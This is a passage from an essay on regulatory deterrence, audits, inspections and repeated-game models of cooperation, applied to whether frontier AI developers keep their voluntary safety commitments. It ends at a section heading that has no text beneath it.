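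Harrington argued that small fines can have a large effect if the regulator keeps track of who broke the rules, so the rest may have complied for financial reasons rather than out of duty. Suppose that compliance costs a factory $100,000 a year and that the regulator keeps two lists. A factory that breaks the rule can expect to pay $10,000 a year in fines if it is on the lenient list and $80,000 if it is on the strict one. Both sums are less than $100,000, so a factory that looked only one year ahead would always break the rule. But the regulator moves violators to the strict list and lets them off it only after an inspection finds them complying. For a factory on the strict list, complying costs $20,000 more this year than breaking the rule. If complying gives it an even chance of returning to the lenient list, where expected fines are $70,000 a year lower, the extra $20,000 is worth spending.

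A factory like this complies only until it gets back onto the lenient list, then breaks the rule again. So the model can explain why companies comply much of the time without any sense of duty, but the compliance it describes doesn't last.

The model has also had a mixed reception. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that the model's result depends heavily on all firms being alike and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. In the laboratory experiment in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), people played the part of firms, and their compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan attribute this to limits on how well people calculate. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation: the agency overlooks some violations in return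 for better compliance elsewhere, so an unpunished breach may be part of a bargain rather than a sign that the agency is weak.

If anything like Harrington's mechanism works for AI, a regulator with small fines could still influence a developer by supervising it more closely after a breach. But the regulator would already have to be inspecting developers, and a company that expects to need only one breach has little reason to care how closely it is supervised afterwards.

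### How one fine affects other companies

Shimshack and Ward also studied what happened after a regulator fined a mill, using the mills' monthly reports of their own emissions and allowing for differences between mills, states, seasons and years. In the year after a fine, violations fell by about two-thirds across the state, and the fined mill improved hardly more than other mills in the state. By the second year, the statewide reduction had shrunk to a little over a quarter.

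The researchers' explanation is that mills do not know how strict their regulator is and learn from how it treats others. When fines are this rare, mills learn a lot from a single one. Formal warnings had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection had much less effect than an additional fine.

The size of the fine had a fairly small effect. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by a further 0.11%, so doubling the fine would reduce them by roughly 7 or 8%. This fits poorly with a simple reading of the formula, in which doubling F has the same effect as doubling p. It makes more sense if mills treat a neighbour's fine as evidence about p, and perhaps about future values of F.

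A two-thirds drop in violations is a large effect for a $48,000 fine, and the true effect may be smaller. Regulators may impose fines after an unusually bad period, when violations would have fallen anyway. The statistical model accounted for bad periods of a few months but might not capture slower changes across a whole state. The mills also reported their own emissions, although employees who lied could go to prison, and the researchers found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present.

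If AI developers learn from each other's penalties in the same way, the first fine on one of them could matter well beyond its cost to that company, because the others would want to know whether more were coming. But a breach of a safety framework may be harder to prove than a mill's breach of its monthly limit, since it may depend on whether a model has reached an ambiguous capability threshold. A regulator that can't easily prove a breach will have trouble convincing developers that it will punish the next one.

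Large companies may also respond to enforcement differently from small ones. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, studied paper mills in the 1980s and found that those owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Perhaps a firm with a legal department can more easily ignore an inspection that leads to no further action.

### Inspections and publicity

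The best evidence that inspections can change what companies do comes from California, where the workplace safety regulator chose some of its targets at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs (Levine, 2012, testimony to the US Congress). The researchers found no harm to employment, sales or credit ratings.

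Because inspections were assigned at random, they very probably caused the difference. Injuries are also a better measure than paperwork, which a company can improve without making anyone safer. It is less clear that the inspections worked through fear of penalties. An inspector may point out a loose guardrail that the manager is glad to fix, and the deterrence formula doesn't account for that. Outside testers at an AI company could likewise find a danger that the staff missed. A developer that accepts its safety rules would then benefit from inspections as much as one that resents them, and perhaps more.

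Inspectors can reach only a small share of workplaces. In 2016, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they covered, according to an early version of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017). Starting in May 2009, OSHA extended its influence cheaply by issuing press releases about most violators whose penalties reached a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions) and sending them to local newspapers and trade publications.

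The cutoff let Johnson (2020) measure the effect of publicity, because a workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first. He compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry near those on either side of the cutoff. Employers near a publicised violator complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as from one press release. In a 2022 presentation, he said that employers within 50 km improved about 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them.

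Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly worried about how workers would respond. The effect was much larger where unions were strong, and an early version of his paper found no improvement where they were weak. In the formula, R is large when the people who learn of a violation can harm the company in response. AI researchers can do this without a union because rival developers compete to hire them, so the result gives some support to Amodei's view that recruits can push companies towards safer practices.

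But OSHA's press releases announced violations that a government inspector had found and penalised. When a watchdog group accuses a developer of breaking its own framework, the developer can dispute both the facts and the meaning of the rule, and staff may not know whom to believe. We can't tell from Johnson's study how much of the effect would remain without an official finding, so it is better evidence for using publicity alongside enforcement than in place of it.

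### Who chooses the auditor

Governments that lack inspectors often ask companies to hire private auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat has required this of many polluting plants since 1996. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The penalties looked severe. If a plant filed no audit, the regulator could close it and cut off its water and electricity. An auditor who filed false reports could lose their certification.

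In practice, plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it typically cost to take the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on the 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. Half of the plants, chosen at random, could no longer pick their auditor. The researchers assigned each of them an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

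Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, presumably because they would attract less attention. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

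The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it does show that harsh penalties achieve little if the company being checked controls the information. This is a problem for AI safety frameworks, because developers run many of the tests themselves. The White House accord's call for an independent outside auditor would help only if the auditor can report bad news without losing business. An auditing firm with a reputation to protect would probably not behave like the cheapest auditors in Gujarat, but a developer could still prefer an auditor who asks fewer questions. The Gujarat results suggest having someone other than the developer choose the auditor, and repeating some of the auditor's tests.

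A second experiment by the same research team and Gujarat's regulator gave a less encouraging result. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes how the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra government inspections. Each of the 481 would get at least one visit a year and a two-in-three chance of another in each of the remaining quarters. The regulator could not choose which plants in this group got the extra visits.

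In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that adding random inspections, which more than doubled the total number, raised compliance only slightly. The regulator had already been choosing its targets well. It inspected half the plants less than once a year but could visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits did. The researchers estimate that inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

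In an earlier version of their paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) used data on 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator and estimated that extreme polluters bore most of the costs of regulation. An ordinary violator therefore had little to fear from another inspection. This may also explain part of Harrington's paradox, since an average over all violations can make enforcement look weak even if the regulator punishes the worst ones severely.

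Random inspections worked rather well in California but not in Gujarat. The difference may lie in what happened after the inspector left, or in what inspectors were looking for. California's inspectors looked for safety hazards, many of which a manager can fix cheaply, while Gujarat's looked for pollution, which a plant may need expensive equipment to reduce. AI safeguards also vary in cost. An inspection might get a developer to repair a faulty filter but not to hold back a finished model.

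Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator could inspect all of them often, but it would still have to choose which models and internal uses to examine. The Gujarat regulator chose its targets well despite having poor information about pollution, and the researchers expect that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. An AI regulator without access to unreleased models might know even less.

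### Studies that find little deterrence

Braithwaite and Makkai ran a fair test of the formula in a study of deterrence published in 1991, and found little support for it. They interviewed the directors of 410 Australian nursing homes, in the same research programme as their later work on fairness. The usual objection that a company is not one person was weaker here than almost anywhere else, because each home was run by one director and had about 40 employees on average.

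The researchers asked each director to imagine that the home kept failing to meet six standards. The director then said how likely the government was to find out, how likely it was to impose each available penalty, and how bad each penalty would be. The penalties ranged from withholding a yearly increase in public funding to withdrawing the home's licence. The researchers multiplied the answers together, as the formula requires, and compared the result with how many of the 31 standards the home met.

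The full calculation had almost no relationship with compliance; its correlation with the inspectors' ratings was −0.01. Neither the severity of penalties nor the chance of receiving them predicted which homes complied. Directors who thought the state government was likely to detect breaches ran slightly more compliant homes, with a correlation of 0.10. But the researchers tested 17 measures of deterrence against two measures of compliance, and only two of the 34 correlations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. The link with state detection remained in most of their simpler models but disappeared when they considered every threat together.

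The study also tested whether deterrence worked better on some directors than on others. It was no stronger in homes run for profit, among directors who owned the home, or among those who believed less in the law. This counts somewhat against the view that people who aren't committed to the rules decide whether to follow them by weighing the penalties.

Penalties may still work despite this result. Some directors admitted that they were guessing at the probabilities. Direct experience may also have hidden a real effect, because the director of a badly run home that has been in trouble with inspectors has good reason to rate the chance of punishment highly. Fear and poor compliance would then appear together even if fear did improve conduct. Finally, the government considered penalties only for serious failures that a home left uncorrected, so most directors were unlikely to face them. The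 studies of paper mills and workplace safety avoid some of these problems because they follow what companies did after a real fine, visit or press release.

A broader review, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), also found weak effects. It combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime and sorted them into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Of the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not consistently. The researchers complain that scholars define "corporate crime" in different ways, so the average may mix different kinds of conduct. I would not expect a law against price-fixing and a limit on wastewater to work equally well, and pooling them can hide a measure that works in one area.

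### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can also make conduct worse. *A Fine is a Price*, a 2000 paper by Gneezy and Rustichini, studied parents who collected their children late from day care, which forced a teacher to stay behind. Six of the ten private centres in the study, all in Haifa, Israel, introduced a fine for lateness and four did not, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*. Lateness increased at the centres with the fine and did not fall when they dropped it.

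One explanation is that parents who came late had felt they were imposing on the teacher, and the fine made them feel they were buying extra care. Economists call this crowding out, because the payment displaces the moral reason to be on time. Gneezy and Rustichini also stress that the fine gave parents information. Before it, nobody had said what would happen to a parent who was often late, and some parents may have feared something worse than a fine. Once the fine was introduced, they knew the penalty, and they still knew it after the fine was removed.

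The second explanation fits a statute with a $1 million maximum well. A developer that once had only a vague worry about how a government would react to a broken promise can now look up the maximum penalty. The first explanation is harder to apply to AI developers. The Bavarian church tax experiment found no clear sign of crowding out among people who already paid, but that tax was already a legal obligation, whereas AI safety frameworks began as promises, as parents' punctuality did in Haifa. Unlike a parent, a company that breaks the law can also face lawsuits and alarm its investors, on top of paying the fine. A small fine is most likely to do harm if managers come to treat it as the only consequence of a breach.

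### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed a way to use penalties without destroying goodwill. They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion, become harsher only if the company fails to respond, and become more lenient again when it starts to cooperate. They pictured the options as a pyramid. Conversation and advice form the wide base because the regulator uses them most. Warnings and fines are higher up, and penalties such as taking away a company's licence are at the top.

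In Braithwaite's own account of responsive regulation, companies cooperate more readily in early conversations with the regulator when they can see that it is able to escalate to the harsher measures at the top of the pyramid. The theory is that a calculating company gives in early to avoid those measures, while a committed company isn't insulted by them because it never needs to face them.

The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar policy from a much more cynical starting point. As Braithwaite explains, Scholz assumed that companies want only to minimise the cost of regulation. He modelled their dealings with the regulator as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. The regulator's best strategy is tit for tat, which means being flexible while the company complies, getting tough when it cheats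 and forgiving it when it stops. Outsiders can't tell whether an AI developer accepts its safety rules, but since both theories lead to much the same policy, a regulator can respond to what the developer does without settling that question.

The evidence for the pyramid is at most suggestive. Schell-Busey and colleagues link their findings to responsive regulation, and the nursing-home results on praise and respectful criticism also fit it. But Shimshack and Ward found no effect from formal warnings, which belong near the bottom of the pyramid. A defender could reply that warnings work only when companies expect tougher penalties to follow, and the mills had little reason to expect a fine. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, objects that scholars have reduced the theory to its diagram and neglected the larger questions Ayres and Braithwaite raised about how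 to regulate capitalist economies.

The greatest difficulty with using tit for tat on AI developers is that the regulator tolerates a first offence. A nursing home that fails an inspection can usually put things right before the next one, but nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model after a developer releases them, so a friendly conversation at that point would be too late. Forgiving first offences also lowers the penalty a company expects for committing one, which is close to Admati and colleagues' complaint about discounts. The pyramid suits late tests and incomplete reports much better, since these happen often enough for a regulator to learn how a company responds. For a release that could cause a catastrophe, the penalty would have to be heavy and believable the first time, or the regulator would need the power to stop the release beforehand.

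## Why agreements among rivals last or break down

A developer that thinks a safety rule is right may still drop it if it has little to fear from regulators and believes a competitor has already dropped it. Most research on this problem concerns agreements between governments, which resemble voluntary commitments between AI companies because no higher authority can punish a breach.

### The collective action problem

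In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to get something all their members want. Each member benefits from the result whether or not they helped achieve it, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. If every leading AI developer spent longer testing its models, all of them would gain from the lower risk of catastrophe. But a developer that skipped the tests while the others kept them, which game theorists call defecting, would get most of that safety and a lead in the market as well.

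People in the industry describe their position similarly. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was inclined to say he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

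*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure, and in the model both sides cut safety work to the minimum. This result depends heavily on leaving out any disaster that would hurt both sides and on assuming that neither side considers how the other will respond later.

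### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Companies that expect to compete for years do have to consider later responses. The standard model for this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers have agreed on a safety rule, and in each round (a year, say, or a generation of models) each decides whether to keep it. Four letters stand for what a developer can get from one round:

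- T, the temptation, is its payoff if it breaks the rule while the other keeps it.
- R, the reward, is its payoff if both keep the rule.
- P, the punishment, is its payoff if both break the rule.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what it gets if it keeps the rule while the other breaks it.

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. (R no longer means reputation, as it did in the deterrence formula.) The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round, and it lies between 0 and 1. It is low if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

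Now suppose that each developer keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and from then on never keeps it again. This threat of permanent retaliation is known as a grim trigger. A developer that always keeps the rule gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

and one that breaks it gets T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the rule is at least as good if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

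δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is the one-round gain from defecting. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. S does not appear in the fraction because a developer considering a breach would defect first, but it still makes the threat of retaliation believable, because P is greater than S and so neither developer wants to be the only one keeping the rule once the agreement has collapsed.

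If a developer earns R = 3 in each round that both keep the rule, T = 5 in the round it breaks the rule alone, and P = 1 in every round after that, the agreement holds only if δ, the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one, is at least 2/4, or 0.5. If T rises to 9, δ must be at least 6/8, or 0.75. For two developers with a δ of 0.6, keeping the rule is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5 each. Breaking it is worth 6.5 when T is 5, so the agreement holds, but 10.5 when T is 9, so it collapses. An agreement between AI developers can therefore work for years and then fail because the next model is worth much more than the last, even if the developers are as patient and honest as before.

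The discount factor may be falling at the same time. If a developer sees a 30% chance that the race will end within a year, its yearly δ can't be above 0.7, however patient its managers are. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how states could verify restraint in AI as computing power grows, suggests that repeated renewal might make agreement easier by giving the parties a longer future to protect, although its model doesn't include it.

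Cooperation can fail even when the condition is met. If each developer expects the other to break the rule, both will break it at any value of δ.

### Hidden breaches and decisive leads

The formula holds only if a rival notices a breach after one round and can still respond. Both conditions may fail with AI, because a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows how capable it is.

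If a breach stays hidden for L rounds, the defector collects T in each one, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). Because δ is below 1, a longer delay makes δ^L smaller and the condition harder to meet.

For a decisive lead, let w be the chance that one round of defecting puts a company so far ahead that retaliation no longer hurts it. It then gets T in every later round. With the remaining chance, 1 − w, the rival retaliates as before. The condition is now

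δ ≥ (T − R) / [(1 − w)(T − P)]

This is the lowest discount factor that keeps the agreement together in each case, with R = 3 and P = 1:

| | T = 5 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival notices after one round | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rival notices after two rounds | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Rival notices after four rounds | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Rival notices after one round, but the defector has a 20% chance of a decisive lead | 0.63 | 0.94 |

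Enough patience can make up for any fixed delay, but not always for a possible decisive lead. Once w reaches 50% in the first column, or 25% in the second, no discount factor below 1 is enough, because a patient company cares about the future profits of having won as well as about future punishment. The agreement therefore depends heavily on whether developers believe that the first to automate AI research will stay ahead for good, and less on whether they are right.

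*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement between states would add least to a defector's chance of winning the AI race. It concludes that a defector would find it hard to build a large lead under an agreement that relies on verification, because the other side could abandon the agreement just as suddenly, even though the ease of leaving may make such an agreement look fragile.

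Faster detection does not always help rivals stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, better detection can at first make things worse, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops.

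### A danger that both sides share

An AI developer that causes a catastrophe would probably ruin its own business, and perhaps its rivals', much as one nuclear operator's accident can damage the whole industry. Even a selfish company therefore has some reason for restraint, whereas in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma a defector suffers only if the other side retaliates.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed below their maximum. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which for two equal firms means advancing only as fast as safety research.

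The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which the researchers represent as a constant rate of disaster, λ. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between these cutoffs, both are possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

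In one of their examples, with λ at 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace but can still end up racing. If the rival is going to race regardless, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profits, against 0.3448 for racing straight away. Slowing down alone reduces its earnings by only about 1.5%, but a firm that maximises profit will still race.

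A grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing in this model if each firm does at least as well when both pace as when both race, and if the disaster rate never gets so high that the threat of racing stops being believable. Hidden progress again makes this harder. If safety research moves at half speed and a firm secretly races for six months, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay in detecting racing by tracking models that have not yet been deployed. When the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay.

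The numbers are illustrations, and real developers differ in ways that the model ignores. The most important difference is probably that both firms in the model know how dangerous racing is. If one developer thinks the danger is much lower than the other does, it may see no reason to cooperate. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, two unsafe players do better in a single round than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that their risk-taking doesn't ruin them. Mutual safety therefore gives the higher expected score only if the chance of ruin is above about 13%. A player who thinks it is 5% would expect to score more if both were unsafe, and so would have no reason to agree to mutual safety.

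In the experiment, falling behind led to unsafe development. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the firm that is behind also races until it catches up, while the leader waits or continues ahead for a while. An agreement that freezes developers in their current order therefore requires the largest concession from the companies that are behind, which have the strongest reason to refuse.

### Management or punishment

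In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane used the logic of repeated games to explain why governments build international institutions that can't compel anyone. An institution can make it easier to find out who is keeping an agreement, which helps reputation and the threat of retaliation discourage cheating. It also saves governments from negotiating every issue from scratch, which is one reason they may keep an institution after the circumstances that produced it have changed. Xinyuan Dai complains that researchers influenced by this idea did little to specify how institutions provide information about compliance. The methods differ greatly between treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, the treaty organisation carries out routine and special inspections itself.

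In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that it is a mistake to focus on cheating. They assume that states tend to keep their treaties, though they concede that nobody can prove this statistically. Reconsidering every obligation takes time and staff, so officials follow a rule unless someone makes a strong case against it. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they feel bound by what they sign. When a state does break a treaty, it has often misread an ambiguous text or lacked the means to comply. Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, so Chayes and Chayes prefer to manage such problems through consultation, technical help and greater openness.

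One observation about the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is that many of the officials at its meetings had drafted its rules themselves and found violations personally embarrassing. The staff who wrote a developer's safety framework may well feel the same about breaking it, at least while they work there.

In a famous reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high, but argue that governments choose which treaties to sign and may avoid the ones that would need enforcement. They give the example of a school-board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. Her district has cut rehearsals by three-quarters, so she attends concerts there and in a district that has not cut them. She finds equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste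 of money. Her conclusion may be wrong, because the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. A cut of 5% holds if each country would punish a breach for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

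The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is more mixed than their argument's reputation might suggest. The SALT II arms treaty was easy to keep because it let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty between the world wars was far more ambitious, and its parties cheated. The United States, for instance, converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. World trade rules gained stronger enforcement as they became more demanding. But the START treaty counts against the argument, because it cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by 40% with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet regime was disappearing and might have disarmed anyway, which is plausible but also convenient for their theory.

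The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that when compliance looks doubtful, states may settle for a looser, more general agreement. Chayes and Chayes hope such an agreement will be a first step toward more serious commitments, while Downs and colleagues doubt that it will be without better enforcement.

Each argument fits part of the record described earlier. Anthropic's three-day delay in testing its models is the kind of lapse that calls for management, and a fine would have achieved little. Its abandoned promise to pause was a much deeper commitment, since keeping it could have made the company fall behind its rivals. That case fits the view of Downs and colleagues that deep commitments need enforcement.

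Compliance can also be high because the countries that sign an agreement were already likely to do what it requires. Beth Simmons had found that countries kept their currency markets open more reliably after accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement, which forbids restrictions on certain payments. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein showed that the countries that signed were already more likely to behave this way. Once she allowed for that, the commitment itself had a much smaller effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a different statistical method still showed a real effect. They disagree with von Stein about how much of the difference is explained by which countries chose to sign, though few people would now say that this explains none of it.

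Companies that promise to follow safety rules may be the ones that would have followed them anyway, and there are too few AI developers to correct for this. The first company to write a safety framework was founded by people worried about AI safety, so we can't infer from its later conduct how a framework would affect a company whose founders weren't. A promise that only identifies willing companies doesn't restrain anyone, though it is still useful to a recruit choosing an employer.

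### Keeping a rule because others keep it

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi described paying taxes as quasi-voluntary compliance. Taxpayers choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. In her account, they keep choosing to pay as long as they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other taxpayers are paying too. Punishing a few evaders matters mostly because it reassures everyone else that they are not being exploited.

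If an AI company wants to keep a safety rule but not be the only one keeping it, a fairly small fine for breaking the rule could reassure the company that its rivals will keep it too. That reassurance could matter more than the fine itself to a company that risks losing the lead.

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that provide this reassurance themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that users had managed successfully, some for centuries, with others that had failed. In the lasting ones, users knew who belonged to the group, could help change the rules, and had cheap ways to settle disputes. They also watched each other or employed monitors who answered to them. On some Spanish irrigation canals, farmers took water in turn, so the farmer waiting had good reason to make sure the one before him stopped on time.

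Penalties in these communities were graduated. A first offense usually brought a small penalty, and repeat offenses brought larger ones. This is almost the opposite of a grim trigger, which ends all cooperation after a single violation. In theory, a grim trigger supports the most demanding agreements because it is the harshest response available. But people make mistakes and misread each other, and a community that ended all cooperation after one farmer left a gate open would not last long. A small fine is enough to show the offender that people noticed and to show everyone else that the rule is still in force.

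*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) supports a similar policy for AI with an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population of developers. Developers could choose whether to pledge to act safely, and their peers or an institution sanctioned those who broke a pledge. When the race was short, this led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario, whereas punishing all risk-taking could do harm. The White House accord is also voluntary, but it has no such sanctions for companies that break their commitments.

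The leading AI developers are few and know each other well, which should help, but they lack other advantages that Ostrom's communities had. New companies can enter, and foreign ones may never join. Developers can't observe each other's training runs as farmers sharing a canal can observe each other's water use. Ostrom also found that users did better when governments recognised their right to organise, and American AI companies can't take that recognition for granted. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that paying subscribers sued the four companies in September, after their leaders had publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but argue that antitrust law forbids the companies to agree to do so. Amodei had already asked for the government to mediate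 such talks or at least enable them. Whatever its outcome, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the exchange of information that contingent compliance needs.

### Political regimes and sudden collapse

Scholars of political regimes have long disagreed about whether people's belief in a government's right to rule keeps it in power. Adam Przeworski argued in a 1986 essay on transitions to democracy that it does not. In his account, people may despise a dictatorship and still obey it because they see no better collective alternative. The regime becomes unstable when such an alternative appears, whatever people thought of the regime before. Johannes Gerschewski's *The Three Pillars of Stability* (2013) gives legitimacy a larger role, explaining the survival of dictatorships by a combination of legitimation, repression and co-optation, which means giving powerful people a stake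 in the regime.

Przeworski's argument applies surprisingly well to companies. A developer may keep its voluntary rules mainly because it expects something worse without them, such as a strict law or a public outcry. If so, the rules are weakest when legislators seem least likely to act, and a government that assures companies they can police themselves removes one of their reasons to do so. In Gerschewski's version, companies may also keep the rules because they believe in them or have gained influence by helping to write them. However, dictatorships can imprison people who object and no one can do that to an AI company, so this literature provides hypotheses more than evidence.

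Timur Kuran explained why it is hard to tell from outside which account is right. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he argues that almost nobody foresaw the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe because people who privately opposed their governments pretended to support them, as open dissent was dangerous. Each person was prepared to protest once enough others did, but how many was enough varied from person to person, and nobody could observe it. A small change could then bring a few people onto the streets, and their example could bring out more.

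The same arithmetic applies to a safety rule. In a hypothetical industry, five developers all keep the rule. The first would drop it once one other developer had, the second once two others had, the third once three had, and the fourth once all four others had. Then new managers at the fifth decide to drop it regardless of what the others do. The first developer follows, which makes two, so the second follows, and soon nobody keeps the rule. If the first had been willing to tolerate one defector, only the fifth would have dropped the rule. In either case, compliance would have been perfect until the fifth developer defected.

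Cascades can also lead developers towards caution. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and other industry leaders all said within days of each other that AI development needed to slow down. Some may have thought so for a while and found it easier to say when others were saying it too. It is just as possible that some were only going along with the others, in which case the agreement could end as easily as the earlier silence did.

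### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some developers' frameworks have clauses that let them loosen a safeguard if a competitor releases a dangerous model without a similar safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI have both included such clauses. In theory, they may serve two legitimate purposes, though they can also be read as a way out of the commitment.

The clause could be a threat, like a mild form of grim trigger. A threat works only if the rival knows about it and expects to lose something when the other company loosens its safeguards. The exception in Anthropic's old policy was in a footnote, which is an odd place for a threat. The rival may lose some of its competitive advantage, and it would be more exposed to a shared disaster, but a company that thinks the danger is small will ignore that exposure.

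The clause could instead make a promise more believable by limiting it to what the company would really do. A developer that won't fall far behind for the sake of a rule is more honest if it says so. Levi's taxpayers also comply on condition that others do, and states collect a great deal of money from them. But taxpayers have a tax office to tell them that others are paying. A developer has to judge for itself whether a rival's model is dangerous and whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, when it would profit from finding that they are not. It may also be wrong, and a rival that sees it loosen its safeguards could invoke its own clause. If there are several developers, the one that cares least about safety can set the standard for all of them, even if it never promised anything.

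A developer can reduce these dangers by wording the clause carefully. Following the example of Ostrom's communities, it could commit to relaxing one safeguard in proportion to the rival's breach and restoring it when the rival complies, with someone else deciding whether there was a breach. ABC News reports that OpenAI intends to match Anthropic's offer of continuing, employee-like access for independent evaluators. Those evaluators could do the waiting farmer's job if they were free to tell competitors, or a body that competitors trust, whether each company is keeping its rules.

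## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

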